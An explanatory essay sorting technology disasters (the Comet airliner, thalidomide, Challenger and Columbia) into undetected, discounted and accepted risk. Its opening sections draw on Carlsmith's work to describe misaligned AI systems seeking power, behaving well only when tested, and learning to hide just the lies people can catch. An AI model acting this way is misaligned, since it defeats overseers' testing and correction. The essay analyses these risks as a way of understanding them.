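# Were the dangers known? Technology disasters sorted by undetected, discounted and accepted risk, and what they suggest for AI

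## Three ways a dangerous technology comes to be used

A technology disaster is an accident in which a machine, drug or industrial process does serious harm through some property of its own. Two planes of the Comet model, the first jet airliner in passenger service, broke up in the air in 1954. Thalidomide, a sedative that many women took for nausea in pregnancy, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019. Inquiries into such disasters usually examine what the people in charge knew beforehand. In some cases they knew nothing of the danger, in others they received warnings but found a reason not to worry, and in others they seem to have understood the danger and carried on.

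A few terms make such cases easier to compare. A *hazard* is a property of a technology that can cause serious harm. A *warning* is evidence of a hazard that someone recorded or reported before the disaster. The *decision-makers* are the people with authority to release, continue or stop the technology. An engineer who finds a crack usually lacks this authority.

Artificial intelligence gives old disasters new relevance. A *misaligned* AI system is one that pursues aims its developers did not intend. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) traces misalignment partly to developers searching for a system whose behaviour meets their criteria, without deeply understanding that system or directly controlling its objectives. A capable system with the wrong aims would have a reason to gain power over people, since power helps with almost any aim. Such a system would try to spread,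 unlike nuclear contamination, which is merely hard to clean up. Preventing this depends on how the system might come into use. Better tests do little about a company that releases a system it already knows is dangerous, and new penalties may do little about a company that sincerely thinks its system is safe.

### Why anyone would release it

Developers have several reasons not to release a dangerous technology. Carlsmith points out that if engineers could not build planes that stayed in the air, people would mostly not fly. A cleaning robot that killed cats would not sell. Companies also lose money when they get safety wrong. Carlsmith cites an estimate of about $20 billion in direct costs from the 737 MAX crashes, with tens of billions more in cancelled orders. Anyone whose own family might die in an accident has another reason to be careful.

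Carlsmith explains dangerous releases by examining the decision to *deploy* an AI system, which means moving it from development and testing to real influence on the world. The decision-makers might be a company, a laboratory or a government. In this scenario the system is misaligned, though they may not know it. Their decision depends on how likely they think misalignment is, and on what they stand to gain and lose if the system is misaligned and if it isn't.

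Carlsmith draws this as a diagram and gives no formula, but it amounts to a small expected-value calculation. Let p be the probability the decision-makers put on the system being misaligned. They deploy if

(1 − p) × G + p × (S − L) > A

where G is the gain from a system that turns out safe, S is whatever a misaligned system still brings in, L is the loss they count if things go wrong, and A is the worth of the best alternative, such as another year of testing. Take some invented numbers: G = 10, S = 4, L = 100 and A = 2. The decision-makers then deploy whenever p is below about 7.5 per cent. Now suppose that most of the harm would fall on other people, and that they count only a tenth of it, so that L = 10. They deploy at any p below 50 per cent.

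Carlsmith calls the framework a toy model, and boards of directors do not work this out on paper, but it usefully separates two ways of arriving at a bad release. The decision-makers' estimate of p can be far too low, or it can be about right and the other terms in the calculation can still favour going ahead.

Several things can make p too low. The developers may have put little effort into looking for dangers, or had weak tools for finding them. They may have tested under conditions unlike those the system later meets, or have no experience of the problem and so not think to suspect it. Unlike an aircraft or a drug, a misaligned AI system that can tell a test from real use also has a reason to behave well in the test, because deployment gives it more influence. Carlsmith therefore worries less about systems that plainly misbehave, which are no use to anyone, than about systems that perform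 very well in testing but have aims nobody has checked.

The gains Carlsmith lists are profit, power, prestige, the pull of scientific discovery, the chance to cure diseases, and the wish to match or beat a competitor. Some of these remain even if the system is misaligned, which is why the formula includes S. A system might earn money for years before it did any harm, or its owners might expect to catch bad behaviour while it was still minor. Carlsmith imagines scientists who have bred chimpanzees much cleverer than people. The chimpanzees will design vaccines and plan election campaigns in return for food, and would seize power if that got them more food. Carlsmith thinks somebody would use them even knowing that they would seize power for more food.

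Decision-makers' interests differ from everyone else's when it comes to losses. A polluter suffers little of the harm from a warming climate, and a developer may likewise suffer little of the harm from an AI accident. Competition makes this worse if each company cuts its testing to keep pace with the others, since every cut gives its rivals a reason to cut theirs. The number of developers matters too. If twenty developers each had an independent 5 per cent chance of a reckless release, the chance of at least one such release would be about 64 per cent. Real developers are not independent, since they may share methods and therefore successes and mistakes. Carlsmith is also careful about how far the argument from competition goes. Drug companies compete hard without an obvious race to the bottom on safety, possibly because regulation, liability and the market have raised minimum standards.

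### The three routes and the test for sorting them

Carlsmith separates beliefs from costs. If we also divide the failures of belief by whether the decision-makers had any evidence of the danger, we get three *routes* by which a dangerous technology comes to be used.

- *Undetected risk*: the decision-makers had no specific evidence of the hazard when they decided.
- *Discounted risk*: evidence of the hazard reached the decision-makers, who judged it false, minor or already dealt with.
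- *Accepted risk*: the decision-makers believed the hazard was real and serious and went ahead for the sake of some benefit.

In the first two, p is too low. In accepted risk the belief is sound enough and the costs and benefits do the damage.

All three could occur with AI even if there were plenty of early trouble. Carlsmith expects that weaker systems may well misbehave visibly before stronger ones can do great harm, and calls such episodes warning shots. More capable systems can better predict which misbehaviour people will catch, so the warnings may stop while the hazard remains, making the next release an undetected risk. Developers may also correct a system's behaviour without correcting its goals. If they penalise it for lying, it may learn to avoid only the lies they can spot, and they will then discount the risk because they believe they have solved the problem. Other developers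 may believe the evidence but accept the risk and continue, for profit or because a rival has done so. Carlsmith compares this to climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus in the 1980s, and the problem is still growing.

Four questions, taken in order, sort a case.

1. Did specific evidence of the hazard exist? If not, the risk was undetected. "Specific" means evidence about this hazard in this technology. Everyone knows that new aircraft sometimes crash, and that does not count.
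2. Did the evidence reach the decision-makers? If it stopped with an engineer or in a filing cabinet, the risk was again undetected, although somebody in the organisation knew.
3. Did the decision-makers believe that the hazard was real and serious? If not, they discounted the risk.
4. Did they go ahead anyway, for some benefit? If so, they accepted the risk. If they stopped, there was probably no disaster, and the case will be missing from any list of disasters.

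Whether a risk counts as undetected or discounted can depend on a single fact. Krausmann and Necci (2021), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, study industrial accidents set off by natural hazards. In August 2002 the Elbe flooded a Czech chemical plant and released more than 80 tonnes of chlorine. The plant had defences against a once-in-a-hundred-years flood, but the water rose 1.3 metres higher than that. Historical records showed that similar floods had hit the area before. If the plant's managers had not seen those records, the case drops out at question 2 as undetected risk. If they had seen them and thought the hundred-year figure good enough, it is discounted risk.

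The second flood is easier to classify. In 2017 Hurricane Harvey flooded a chemical plant in Texas that stored organic peroxides, which catch fire unless they stay cold. The main power and then the backup generators failed, and the chemicals burned. The authorities evacuated 200 residents, and 21 people went to hospital. The company's insurer had warned it of the flood risk, but the company did not think it credible that water would cut off the power and cooling. This was a discounted risk, provided the insurer's warning reached the people who could have acted on it.

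A technology also passes through many decisions, and beliefs change between them. Suppose a firm launches a heater after honest tests that show nothing wrong. Two years later it hears of four fires, blames customers for covering the vents, and keeps selling. The next winter one of the heaters burns down a hotel. The risk was undetected at launch, but the firm had discounted it by the time of the hotel fire. The baseline rule is to classify a case by what the decision-makers believed when they made the last decision that could have prevented the disaster, so the heater counts as discounted risk. Because evidence builds up over time, this rule tends to reduce the number of cases counted as undetected.

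The test has other difficulties, the plainest being that belief comes in degrees and question 3 wants a yes or a no.

### Two older schemes

Writers on risk have drawn similar distinctions before. The best-known label is Nassim Taleb's "black swan", an extreme event that nothing in past experience pointed to and that people explain easily afterwards. Terje Aven, a risk researcher at the University of Stavanger, and Bodil Krohn divided such events into three types in *A new perspective on how to understand, assess and manage risk* (2014). In Krausmann and Necci's summary, the first type is unknown to science. The second is unknown to the people concerned but known to others, as when one company follows a safety practice that another has never heard of. The third is known to everyone involved, but they judge it too improbable to matter.

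Events unknown to science are undetected risks, because there was no evidence for anyone to have. Events known only to others are mostly undetected risks too, and they leave the sorting test at question 2. The match is worse for events that people judged too improbable. These are usually discounted risks, because the evidence arrived and somebody decided it was minor. Yet Krausmann and Necci also describe them as the acceptance of a certain level of risk, which does not distinguish a manager who dismisses a flood because it will practically never happen from one who expects it within ten years and keeps the plant open for the revenue. Aven and Krohn's scheme has no place for the second manager, whom the flood would not surprise. That is reasonable in a classification of surprises, but it leaves out the clearest form of accepted risk.

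Judgements that a hazard is improbable also differ in how much evidence supports them. The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association's *Black Swans* (2017), to which Aven was a key contributor, compares a 50 per cent chance of heads with a 50 per cent chance of a terrorist attack. The probabilities are equal, but the one for the coin is based on a great deal of knowledge and the other perhaps on very little. A risk counts as discounted whether decision-makers dismissed the hazard on strong evidence or on a guess, so the label does not imply that they were reasonable or unreasonable.

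Krausmann and Necci would reserve the term "black swan" for events unknown to science because, they argue, using it more widely gives managers an excuse. Their main example is the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident, which the plant's operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company, treated as beyond regular expectations. The Japanese parliament's investigation called it a man-made disaster and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the company.

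Max Bazerman of Harvard Business School and Michael Watkins, by contrast, studied disasters that should have surprised nobody, which they call predictable surprises. *Hurricane Katrina as a Predictable Surprise* (Irons, 2006) quotes the definition from their book, in which leaders "unquestionably had all the data and insight they needed" to see a crisis coming and failed to prevent it. The paper applies this definition to New Orleans before the hurricane of 2005. In 2001 the US Federal Emergency Management Agency had ranked hurricane damage to the city among the three most likely catastrophic disasters facing the country, and the army engineers responsible for the levees had known since the early 1980s that they might breach. Prevention would have cost a lot upfront, for a benefit that might never have come.

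Watkins and Bazerman trace predictable surprises to three failures, as described in Okoli's *Was the COVID-19 pandemic a predictable surprise?* (2021). People may miss the warning signs (recognition), identify a threat but give it too little urgency (prioritisation), or fail to organise the resources to deal with it (mobilisation).

These failures do not match the three routes one to one. Hazards for which there was no evidence fall outside the scheme, since a predictable surprise requires that the information was available. A failure of recognition may be undetected risk, if the warning signs never reached the people in charge, or discounted risk, if the signs reached them but none of them understood what they meant. A failure of prioritisation may be discounted risk, if leaders ranked a threat low because they thought it minor, or accepted risk, if they thought it serious but wanted something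 else more. A failure of mobilisation matches none of the routes, because leaders who believe in a hazard and try to stop the technology, but do it badly, have not gone ahead for the sake of a benefit. If they keep it running and earning money in the meantime, though, the case starts to look like accepted risk.

Okoli objects that the three failures overlap. The late lockdowns of 2020 in Britain, Italy, France and the United States were failures of both recognition and prioritisation, and neglect of care homes early in the pandemic led to a failure to supply them. Asking the four questions in order, and stopping at the first answer that settles the case, avoids coding one decision twice, but the failures can still overlap. Bazerman likewise says in the Harvard Gazette's *Missed opportunities* (2014) that the truth is "often somewhere in the middle" between not noticing a problem and noticing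 it without acting. He describes busy people who see something they cannot interpret, doubt that bad news would make them happier, and do not look further. Such a case counts as discounted risk if what they saw was specific enough to be evidence, and as undetected risk if they had only a vague unease.

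## The Comet airliner and thalidomide: hazards that testing missed

The Comet and thalidomide seem to be among the clearest examples of undetected risk. Both did well in their makers' tests, then did terrible harm in ways the tests had not revealed. But neither fits the category perfectly, because both stayed in use after the first signs of trouble, and thalidomide had two separate hazards that came to light at different times.

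### How the Comet passed its tests

The British manufacturer de Havilland began designing the Comet in 1946, and the aircraft carried its first paying passengers on 2 May 1952. Its jet engines were economical only above about 35,000 feet, roughly twice the height at which other airliners cruised. Passengers cannot breathe the air at that height, so the cabin had to hold a much higher pressure than the air outside. The difference, known here as the working pressure P, was 8.25 pounds per square inch, about 50% more than in other airliners.

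Every flight therefore stretched the cabin's thin aluminium skin and then let it relax. Repeated loading like this can cause *metal fatigue*, in which metal breaks under a load much smaller than it could hold steadily. The higher the stress, the fewer cycles the metal survives. Nominally identical parts also last for very different lengths of time, a variation engineers call scatter.

Engineers had studied metal fatigue for about a century before the Comet crashes. Time's *The Fate of Yoke Peter* reports that when the public inquiry opened in 1954, the government's lawyer began with a Nevil Shute novel whose hero predicts that fatigue will bring down an airliner. But knowing that metal can fatigue is not specific evidence about the Comet's cabin. Early designers of metal airliners had concentrated on static strength, meaning the largest single load a structure can bear, and Wanhill, Molent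 and Barter write that they gave fatigue little or no thought. By 1951 gusts had broken the wings of some transport aircraft unexpectedly early, so engineers had begun to test wings for fatigue, but they did not yet think cabins needed such tests.

The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955) gives the fullest account of what de Havilland did instead. British rules required a cabin that showed no permanent damage at 1⅓ P and did not break below 2 P. De Havilland designed for 2½ P and tested two large sections of cabin to 2 P. Its engineers and the Air Registration Board, which set the technical rules for British civil aircraft, believed that a cabin that survived 2 P undamaged would not fail from fatigue at P.

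Confidence in that rule weakened from the middle of 1952. In June 1953 the Board proposed that cabins should also survive 15,000 pressurisations at somewhat more than P, to allow for scatter. De Havilland reused the front section of cabin from its strength tests, repeatedly pressurising it to about P. In September 1953, after about 18,000 cycles, the skin failed at the corner of a window, where a crack had grown from a small defect.

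De Havilland understandably took this as good news. No Comet had yet made more than about 800 pressurised flights, and the firm was planning for a working life of about 10,000. Even a pessimistic estimate would have given little reason for alarm. The court's experts later estimated that the lifespans of highly stressed structures could vary by a factor of nine or more. If the test section had been the strongest in a nine-to-one range, the weakest Comet would still have lasted 2,000 flights.

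On 10 January 1954 a Comet known as Yoke Peter, from the last letters of its registration, broke up near the island of Elba and killed all 35 people aboard. It had made 1,290 pressurised flights. On 8 April another Comet, Yoke Yoke, crashed near Naples after 900 such flights.

### What the water tank showed

Ten days after the second loss, Sir Arnold Hall, director of the Royal Aircraft Establishment at Farnborough, the government's aviation laboratory, decided to test a whole Comet cabin for fatigue. His staff lowered a third aircraft, Yoke Uncle, into a tank and filled both the tank and the cabin with water. A cabin full of compressed air would have exploded like a 500-pound bomb and destroyed the evidence. Water hardly compresses, so a cabin filled with it bursts gently. The staff then pumped water in and out to imitate flights, flexed the wings to imitate gusts, and raised the pressure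 to 1⅓ P about once every 1,000 cycles.

Yoke Uncle had already made 1,230 real flights. After 1,830 simulated ones the skin split, again from the corner of a window.

| Cabin | Pressurisations before failure |
|---|---|
| De Havilland's test section, 1953 | about 18,000 |
| Yoke Uncle, in the tank | 3,060 |
| Yoke Peter, near Elba | 1,290 |
| Yoke Yoke, near Naples | 900 |

Strain gauges suggested that the metal at the edge of the window carried about 43,000 pounds per square inch at working pressure, or two-thirds of the stress that would break it outright. De Havilland had calculated 28,000, but that figure was an average over two or three inches of skin, so it missed the peak.

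De Havilland at first thought the higher figure unreliable. Doubling the pressure should have doubled the stress to 86,000, far above the alloy's breaking point of about 65,000, but the firm's own section had survived 2 P. The reason it survived also largely explains why it lasted 18,000 cycles. Aluminium alloy stretches permanently before it snaps. At 2 P the metal at the window corners stretched in this way, while the skin around it stayed springy. When the pressure came off, the surrounding skin returned to its old size and squeezed the corners. After that, each ordinary pressurisation had to undo the squeeze before it could pull on the corners, so the peak stress was much lower than in a new cabin. The strength test had made the specimen more resistant to fatigue. Aircraft in service were never pressurised to 2 P, and Yoke Uncle had never been taken above 1⅓ P.

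The court called this at least a partial explanation. A stiff bulkhead also closed off the test section near the windows and may have changed the stresses there. Walter Tye, the Air Registration Board's chief technical officer, was still not quite convinced that fatigue was to blame, because two aircraft had failed at about a third of the life found in the tank. But lives of 900 and 3,060 differ by a factor of little more than three, which is well within normal scatter. Fatigue in the Naples crash was only inferred, because nobody could salvage the wreckage. The minister told Parliament that the court could give no positive answer about the cause of that crash (Hansard, 1955).

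At the inquiry, R. H. T. Harper, de Havilland's chief structural engineer, said he was aware that overloading a specimen might lengthen its life, but had thought 18,000 cycles left ample margin for this effect. The court considered this reasonable given what was known at the time and found nobody negligent. In IMechE's *Learning from past mistakes*, a reader who had been a junior member of the Farnborough team likewise recalls that engineers did not then understand fatigue at high stress over few cycles.

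The Elba crash was therefore an undetected risk. The closest thing to a warning was the crack of September 1953, but under the theory of the day, a crack after 18,000 cycles was evidence for the cabin's safety. De Havilland deserves some criticism for reusing an old test section, because a fresh one might well have failed much sooner. But that is a criticism of how the company looked for the hazard, since it had not found the hazard and dismissed it.

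### The return to service between the crashes

The state airline, British Overseas Airways Corporation, stopped its Comet passenger flights immediately after the Elba crash. A committee drawn from the airline, de Havilland and the Air Registration Board then listed the possible causes, including vibrating control surfaces, gusts, fatigue, a burst cabin and an engine fire. They thought fire was the most likely. Their main concern about fatigue was the wing, because cracks had just appeared in a prototype's wing during testing. They also considered a burst cabin, but looked mostly at the window panels. De Havilland's engineers still believed the 18,000 cycles had removed any doubt about the cabin itself.

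Engineers then modified the aircraft to guard against one possible cause after another. They fitted steel plate around the turbines in case a blade broke off, although this had never happened. Lord Brabazon, the Air Registration Board's chairman, assured the minister that the changes would cover "every possibility that imagination has suggested as a likely cause". But the chairman of the Air Safety Board, a separate group of advisers, told the minister on 5 March that nobody had found a satisfactory cause. He said the board could not rule out a common cause with the loss of another Comet in a storm near Calcutta in 1953. The board still recommended a return to normal service.

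Flights resumed on 23 March. Yoke Peter's engines had reached the manufacturer for examination only two days earlier, and most of the cabin was still on the seabed. Yoke Yoke crashed on 8 April.

The second crash seems best classified as a discounted risk. An airliner had already broken up in good weather, which was strong evidence that it had some dangerous property, even if nobody could say which. The officials knew this and judged that the modifications had dealt with it. The risk counts as undetected if the hazard is described narrowly as a short fatigue life in the cabin, which nobody yet had evidence of, but that seems too generous to the officials. It was not an accepted risk, because they seem to have sincerely believed the aircraft was now safe.

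In their defence, they had less evidence than Hall did. The similarity of the two crashes was one of the main reasons his team suspected the cabin, and it was August before a fishing boat netted the piece of cabin roof where Yoke Peter first split. But the tank test could be done without wreckage, using an old Comet, a tank and a few months, all of which were available in January.

### Reasonable beliefs that prove false

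In *Anatomy of a Disaster*, the sociologist John Downer (2010) calls accidents like the one off Elba *epistemic accidents*, which happen because a technological assumption proves wrong even though there were good reasons to hold it beforehand. No test reproduces the world completely, so engineers must choose which features to include, and they choose them using the same theory that the test is supposed to check.

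Downer's main example is Aloha Airlines Flight 243. On 28 April 1988 an eighteen-foot strip of fuselage tore off a Boeing 737 at 24,000 feet over Hawaii, killing a flight attendant. The pilots landed the damaged plane. Boeing had divided the skin into ten-inch panels with reinforcing straps between them, so that any tear would flap open harmlessly and let the air out. The design allowed for cracks up to 40 inches long, and Boeing expected inspectors to find fatigue cracks well before they reached that length. It had not foreseen that many tiny cracks along a row of rivets could suddenly join into one.

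Boeing had tested thoroughly for fatigue. It pressurised half a fuselage 150,000 times, twice the number of flights it had designed the aircraft for, and found no major cracks. But the test fuselage was new, its aluminium sheets were properly glued together, and it sat in a dry laboratory. The Aloha aircraft dated from 1969 and flew in warm, salty air. Its sheets had bonded badly, so salt water crept between them, corroded the metal and strained the rivets. Boeing had counted pressurisations because everyone thought those mattered most, so its test left out the effects of age, salt and poor bonding.

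The Comet crash of January 1954 fits Downer's description at least as well. Downer expects such accidents mostly in innovative technologies, and the Comet was the first jet airliner. The accidents disprove engineering beliefs, as this one disproved the belief that a strong cabin would also be durable, and engineers can use what they learn from them. They also tend to happen again, because the false belief is built into every copy of the design. Downer contrasts them with Charles Perrow's "normal accidents", freak combinations of small faults that will probably never recur in the same form.

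The tendency to recur counts against the decision of March 1954. When a new kind of aircraft breaks up and nobody can say why, a leading possibility is that the whole fleet was designed on a false belief, and people who hold that belief will probably leave it off their list of causes. Downer warns that anyone who waits for engineers to resolve every disagreement will never fly. That is a good answer to a demand for certainty about every detail, but a weaker one when an aircraft has just broken up for unknown reasons.

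An epistemic accident can come from a risk that people knew about but discounted. The industry already knew that some early 737s had bonding faults that caused cracks, but it thought slow crack growth and regular inspection kept them under control. Aloha therefore looks more like a discounted risk than an undetected one, though on Downer's account the discounting was reasonable. The US accident investigators criticised Aloha's maintenance, and Downer accepts that others may read the case differently. Downer also concedes that companies could use the idea of epistemic accidents as an excuse, and there is no simple rule for telling which accidents qualify.

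### Thalidomide's two hazards

The German company Chemie Grünenthal first made thalidomide in 1954 and began selling it in 1957. The drug was sold in 46 countries as a sedative and a remedy for morning sickness. Grünenthal and the British distributor withdrew it in November 1961, and by 1962 it was off the market in most of the world. *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis* (Vargesson, 2015) reports that it caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children. Many had shortened or missing limbs, and others had damage to the heart, eyes or ears. The drug also ended an unknown number of pregnancies.

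Grünenthal's animal tests showed that thalidomide made animals sleepy and killed hardly any, even at high doses. *The organization, weaknesses, and challenges of the control of thalidomide in Brazil* recounts that the company then printed leaflets recommending it for conditions ranging from tuberculosis to fear of medical examinations, and for pregnant women. Regulators did not require more testing. *Thalidomide upper limb embryopathy* notes that they approved the drug before anyone had screened it in humans. Grünenthal maintains that its testing met the standards of the time, and people still dispute exactly what it tested.

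Animal tests showed little harm from thalidomide for several reasons. *Thalidomide-Revisited* says the evidence of safety came only from rodents, and mice are much less sensitive to the drug than rabbits or monkeys. Vargesson writes that the reason for this difference is still unclear and that the disaster was the first demonstration that species can differ in this way. Animals also absorb swallowed thalidomide poorly, so most of a huge dose may pass through the body unabsorbed.

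Even a perfect test for poisoning in adults would have missed thalidomide's worst harm, because the drug can damage an embryo while the mother may feel only drowsy. This damage occurs only between about the 20th and 36th day after conception, and *Peripheral Nerve Dysfunction in Middle-Aged Subjects Born with Thalidomide Embryopathy* notes that a single tablet in that period can be enough.

When thalidomide was launched in 1957, the risk of birth defects was undetected. The disaster was hardly an epistemic accident, though, because Grünenthal's ignorance was much easier to avoid than de Havilland's. De Havilland tested the Comet's cabin beyond what the rules required, while Grünenthal recommended thalidomide to pregnant women without good evidence that it was safe for them.

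Reports of deformed babies were appearing by 1959, but at first doctors did not connect them with the drug, or people denied the connection. Widukind Lenz in Germany and William McBride in Australia independently traced the defects to thalidomide in 1961. The risk counts as undetected until then, unless someone had already told Grünenthal's managers about the link. It is still disputed when the company learned of it. If it knew earlier, its later sales were a discounted risk or worse.

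H. Weicker, who was studying the German cases, came close to identifying thalidomide as the cause. He wrote to medical centres in the United States to ask whether they had seen similar defects, and only Cincinnati had. Merrell, the company that hoped to sell thalidomide in America, was based there and had been giving it to doctors for trials. But letters from Grünenthal encouraged Weicker's mistaken impression that the drug was already on sale across the country. He reasoned that the defects should then have appeared everywhere, and decided thalidomide could not be the cause.

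The nerve damage, by contrast, was reported while thalidomide was still on sale. From about 1959, doctors described numbness and tingling in the feet and then the hands of people who had taken it for months. At the end of 1960 a British doctor, Leslie Florence, reported these symptoms in the *British Medical Journal*, along with cold, pale toes, unsteadiness and cramps at night, according to *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance*. Germany made the drug prescription-only mainly because of the nerve damage, and European labels mentioned it. Yet advertisements called the drug completely safe until it was withdrawn, as Vargesson points out.

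At launch this risk was undetected too. By 1960 it was discounted, because Grünenthal knew of the damage and sold the drug as if the damage hardly mattered. The risk could even count as accepted, since a company that puts a warning on a label presumably believes the effect is real. But we can't tell from the label whether Grünenthal's managers thought the effect was serious.

### How Frances Kelsey withheld approval

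Frances Kelsey joined the US Food and Drug Administration in August 1960 and received Merrell's application about a month later. In an interview published by the FDA, she recalls that her supervisors gave it to her because she was new and sleeping pills were supposed to be easy to review. The agency had sixty days to object, and if it didn't, the company could start selling. But the agency could declare an application incomplete, and Kelsey and her colleagues kept doing so.

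Their first objections were about the evidence Merrell had submitted, not about nerve damage or birth defects. The chemist found gaps and mistranslations from the German. The pharmacologist asked whether thalidomide looked harmless in animals only because they absorbed so little of it. Kelsey thought many of the thirty or so doctors' reports were closer to testimonials than to studies. Her husband, also a pharmacologist, was struck by the claim that the drug had no lethal dose. UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe* quotes his response: "No other substance can make that claim." Like the Comet's 18,000 cycles, the result was so good that it deserved suspicion. Merrell sent more studies, and Kelsey rejected those as well, according to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026).

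In early 1961 Kelsey came across Florence's letter in the journal. Joseph Murray, Merrell's representative, had already seen it but had not mentioned it to her. He went to Europe to investigate and came back suggesting that the damage was not very serious and might come from poor diet. Kelsey asked for documents and had Merrell question the doctors who had used the drug for long periods. Several more cases turned up.

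The nerve damage made her think about pregnancy. If a few months of the drug could injure an adult's nerves, up to nine months might injure a fetus. She also had recent precedents in an antibiotic that had proved toxic to newborns and in hormones, given to prevent miscarriage, that had partly masculinised some baby girls. Merrell's only study of pregnant women covered the last stage of pregnancy. Murray argued that so many people took the drug that any problem would already have shown up. KevinMD's *how one woman prevented a pharmaceutical disaster* (2019) quotes her memo of 26 September 1961, which recorded her concern about the fetus. Merrell was then pressing for a release date before Christmas. On 30 November Murray telephoned to say that the German company was withdrawing the drug.

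Kelsey never claimed to have found the danger. She says she objected on "theoretical grounds" and that the news surprised her. Nobody at the FDA had specific evidence of birth defects, so the hazard counts as undetected by the sorting test. Kelsey was still able to stop it because she had good evidence of nerve damage, a sensible worry about pregnancy, and the power to make the company prove its case.

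Kelsey was also a little lucky. If Merrell had filed a careful application in September 1960, the sixty days would have run out before Florence's letter appeared. She suspects the company took less care because the drug was already selling well in Europe.

Some thalidomide still reached American patients despite Kelsey's refusal to approve it. Merrell had given it to more than 1,000 doctors, telling some of them that approval was close and that they need not bother much with records. The FDA learned of seventeen affected births in the United States, about half of them involving tablets from abroad. Merrell halted its trials after the German withdrawal, but in December 1961 it wrote only to the few dozen investigators named in its application. It did not contact the other doctors until February or March 1962. Kelsey recalls that the company still hoped the link to birth defects would prove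 false, so for those months they were a discounted risk in America. Congress tightened the drug laws later that year. Under the new rules, companies had to send the FDA their safety evidence before testing a drug on people, and doctors had to obtain their patients' consent.

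## Challenger and Columbia: how NASA explained away repeated warnings

NASA managers had far more warning before they lost two space shuttles than officials had when they returned the Comet to service in March 1954, after one unexplained crash. Hot gas had damaged seals in the shuttle's booster rockets on many flights before *Challenger* broke up, 73 seconds after launch, on 28 January 1986. Foam had been falling off the shuttle's fuel tank for two decades when a piece of it fatally damaged *Columbia* in January 2003. Each accident killed all seven people aboard. Both times, engineers had recorded the earlier damage, and managers who heard about it decided the shuttle was safe to fly.

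### A joint that opened under pressure

Two solid-fuel boosters provided most of the shuttle's thrust for the first two minutes. The contractor Morton Thiokol made each booster in Utah in four steel sections, which NASA stacked in Florida. The three joints between the sections were called field joints. Each had two rubber O-rings, just over a quarter of an inch thick, that circled the booster to stop burning gas from leaking out. When the motor lit, gas pressure was supposed to push the primary ring into the gap and seal it. The secondary ring was the backup, and a layer of putty shielded both from the heat.

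The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), usually called the Rogers Commission, traced the trouble back to a 1977 test in which engineers filled a booster case with water at one and a half times its working pressure. Thiokol had calculated that pressure would squeeze the two sides of the joint together, but they bent apart by up to 0.052 inches. The rings sealing the joint therefore had to spring outwards very quickly after ignition to stay in contact with the metal.

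Thiokol did not think this mattered much, but engineers at the Marshall Space Flight Center, the NASA centre in Alabama that managed the boosters, strongly disagreed. One of them, Leon Ray, wrote in October 1977 that leaving the design alone was "unacceptable". He then drafted two memos for his chief to sign, the first of which warned of leaks and "resulting catastrophic failure". The Commission found no reply to either memo. Marshall and Thiokol were still arguing about how far the joint opened when *Challenger* flew.

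### How damaged seals came to seem acceptable

Nobody expected hot gas to reach the rings, so they were not designed to withstand it. But gas reached one on the second shuttle flight. The table shows the main evidence that followed and the reasons managers gave for continuing to fly. "Erosion" means that gas burned away part of a ring, and "blow-by" means that gas got past a ring before it sealed.

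| Date | Evidence | Reason for flying on |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Erosion of 0.053 inches on a primary ring | None recorded: the next flight's reviews did not discuss it |
| December 1982 | Tests show that the secondary ring may not seal | The primary ring should hold by itself |
| February 1984 | Erosion in a field joint and a nozzle joint | Worst erosion predicted was 0.090 inches, and a ring had sealed in the laboratory with 0.095 missing |
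| January 1985 | Blow-by in two field joints on the coldest flight so far | Brief exposure to gas, and a backup ring |
| April 1985 | A primary ring in a nozzle joint never seals and loses 0.171 inches, and the secondary erodes too | A weak leak test had missed a bad ring, so use a stronger one |

In 1980 NASA classed the field joint as "Criticality 1R", meaning that its failure could destroy the shuttle but that it had a backup, the secondary ring. Marshall removed the R in December 1982, and the new entry listed the effect of a leak as the loss of "mission, vehicle and crew". Shuttle rules required a backup, so the programme needed a waiver, which a headquarters official signed the following March, a week before the next launch. But many of the people involved still believed the backup would work. Glynn Lunney, who managed the shuttle programme at the time, told the Commission he had expected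 the secondary ring to work except when the parts fit badly. Managers were still citing the ring as a reason to fly two years after NASA had formally stopped relying on it.

The safety margins were also weaker than they looked. In 1984 the margin was about 5 per cent, because the predicted maximum erosion was 0.090 inches and a ring had sealed in tests with 0.095 inches missing. Later tests showed that a ring could seal with 0.125 inches missing, which made the field joints look safer, but then a nozzle joint's ring lost 0.171 inches. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, explained that the prediction applied only to rings that sealed, and this one never had. He was probably right, but Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, pointed out that if the model was so wrong about the nozzle joint, NASA should have doubted it for the field joints too.

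Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, objected to calling any of this a safety margin. If a beam in a bridge cracks a third of the way through when a truck drives over it, he argued, the bridge does not have a safety factor of three, because the beam was not supposed to crack at all. He called it "a kind of Russian roulette" to fly again because the last flight had survived.

The stronger leak test also increased scorching of the rings. Before each flight, technicians pumped air between the two rings to check that they sealed. At low pressure the putty could hold the air back and hide a faulty ring, so NASA raised the pressure. The air then blew holes in the putty, and during launch those holes directed jets of hot gas at the rings. Mulloy and Thiokol's engineers knew this and accepted the extra scorching to be more certain that the rings worked.

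Mulloy did treat the failure of April 1985 as serious. He imposed a "launch constraint", which was meant to hold up flights until somebody solved the problem or explained why it was safe to continue. He then waived it for six flights in a row. Jesse Moore, who ran space flight at NASA headquarters, did not know the constraint existed, and neither did Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme from Houston. NASA's rules required Marshall to tell Aldrich's office about it.

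Engineers at Thiokol were getting frightened. On 31 July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, a seal specialist, wrote to Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering. He said that if the same thing happened in a field joint, it would be a "jump ball" whether the joint held, and that the result could be "loss of human life". Thiokol set up a task force, but its members could not get parts or help. In October one of them, Robert Ebeling, began a report with the word "HELP!" In December Marshall asked Thiokol to close long-standing problems. Thiokol's Brian Russell asked to close the joint problem, although nobody had fixed it. When the Commission asked him why, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Five days before the launch, Marshall's tracking system listed the problem as closed, which Mulloy said was a clerical error.

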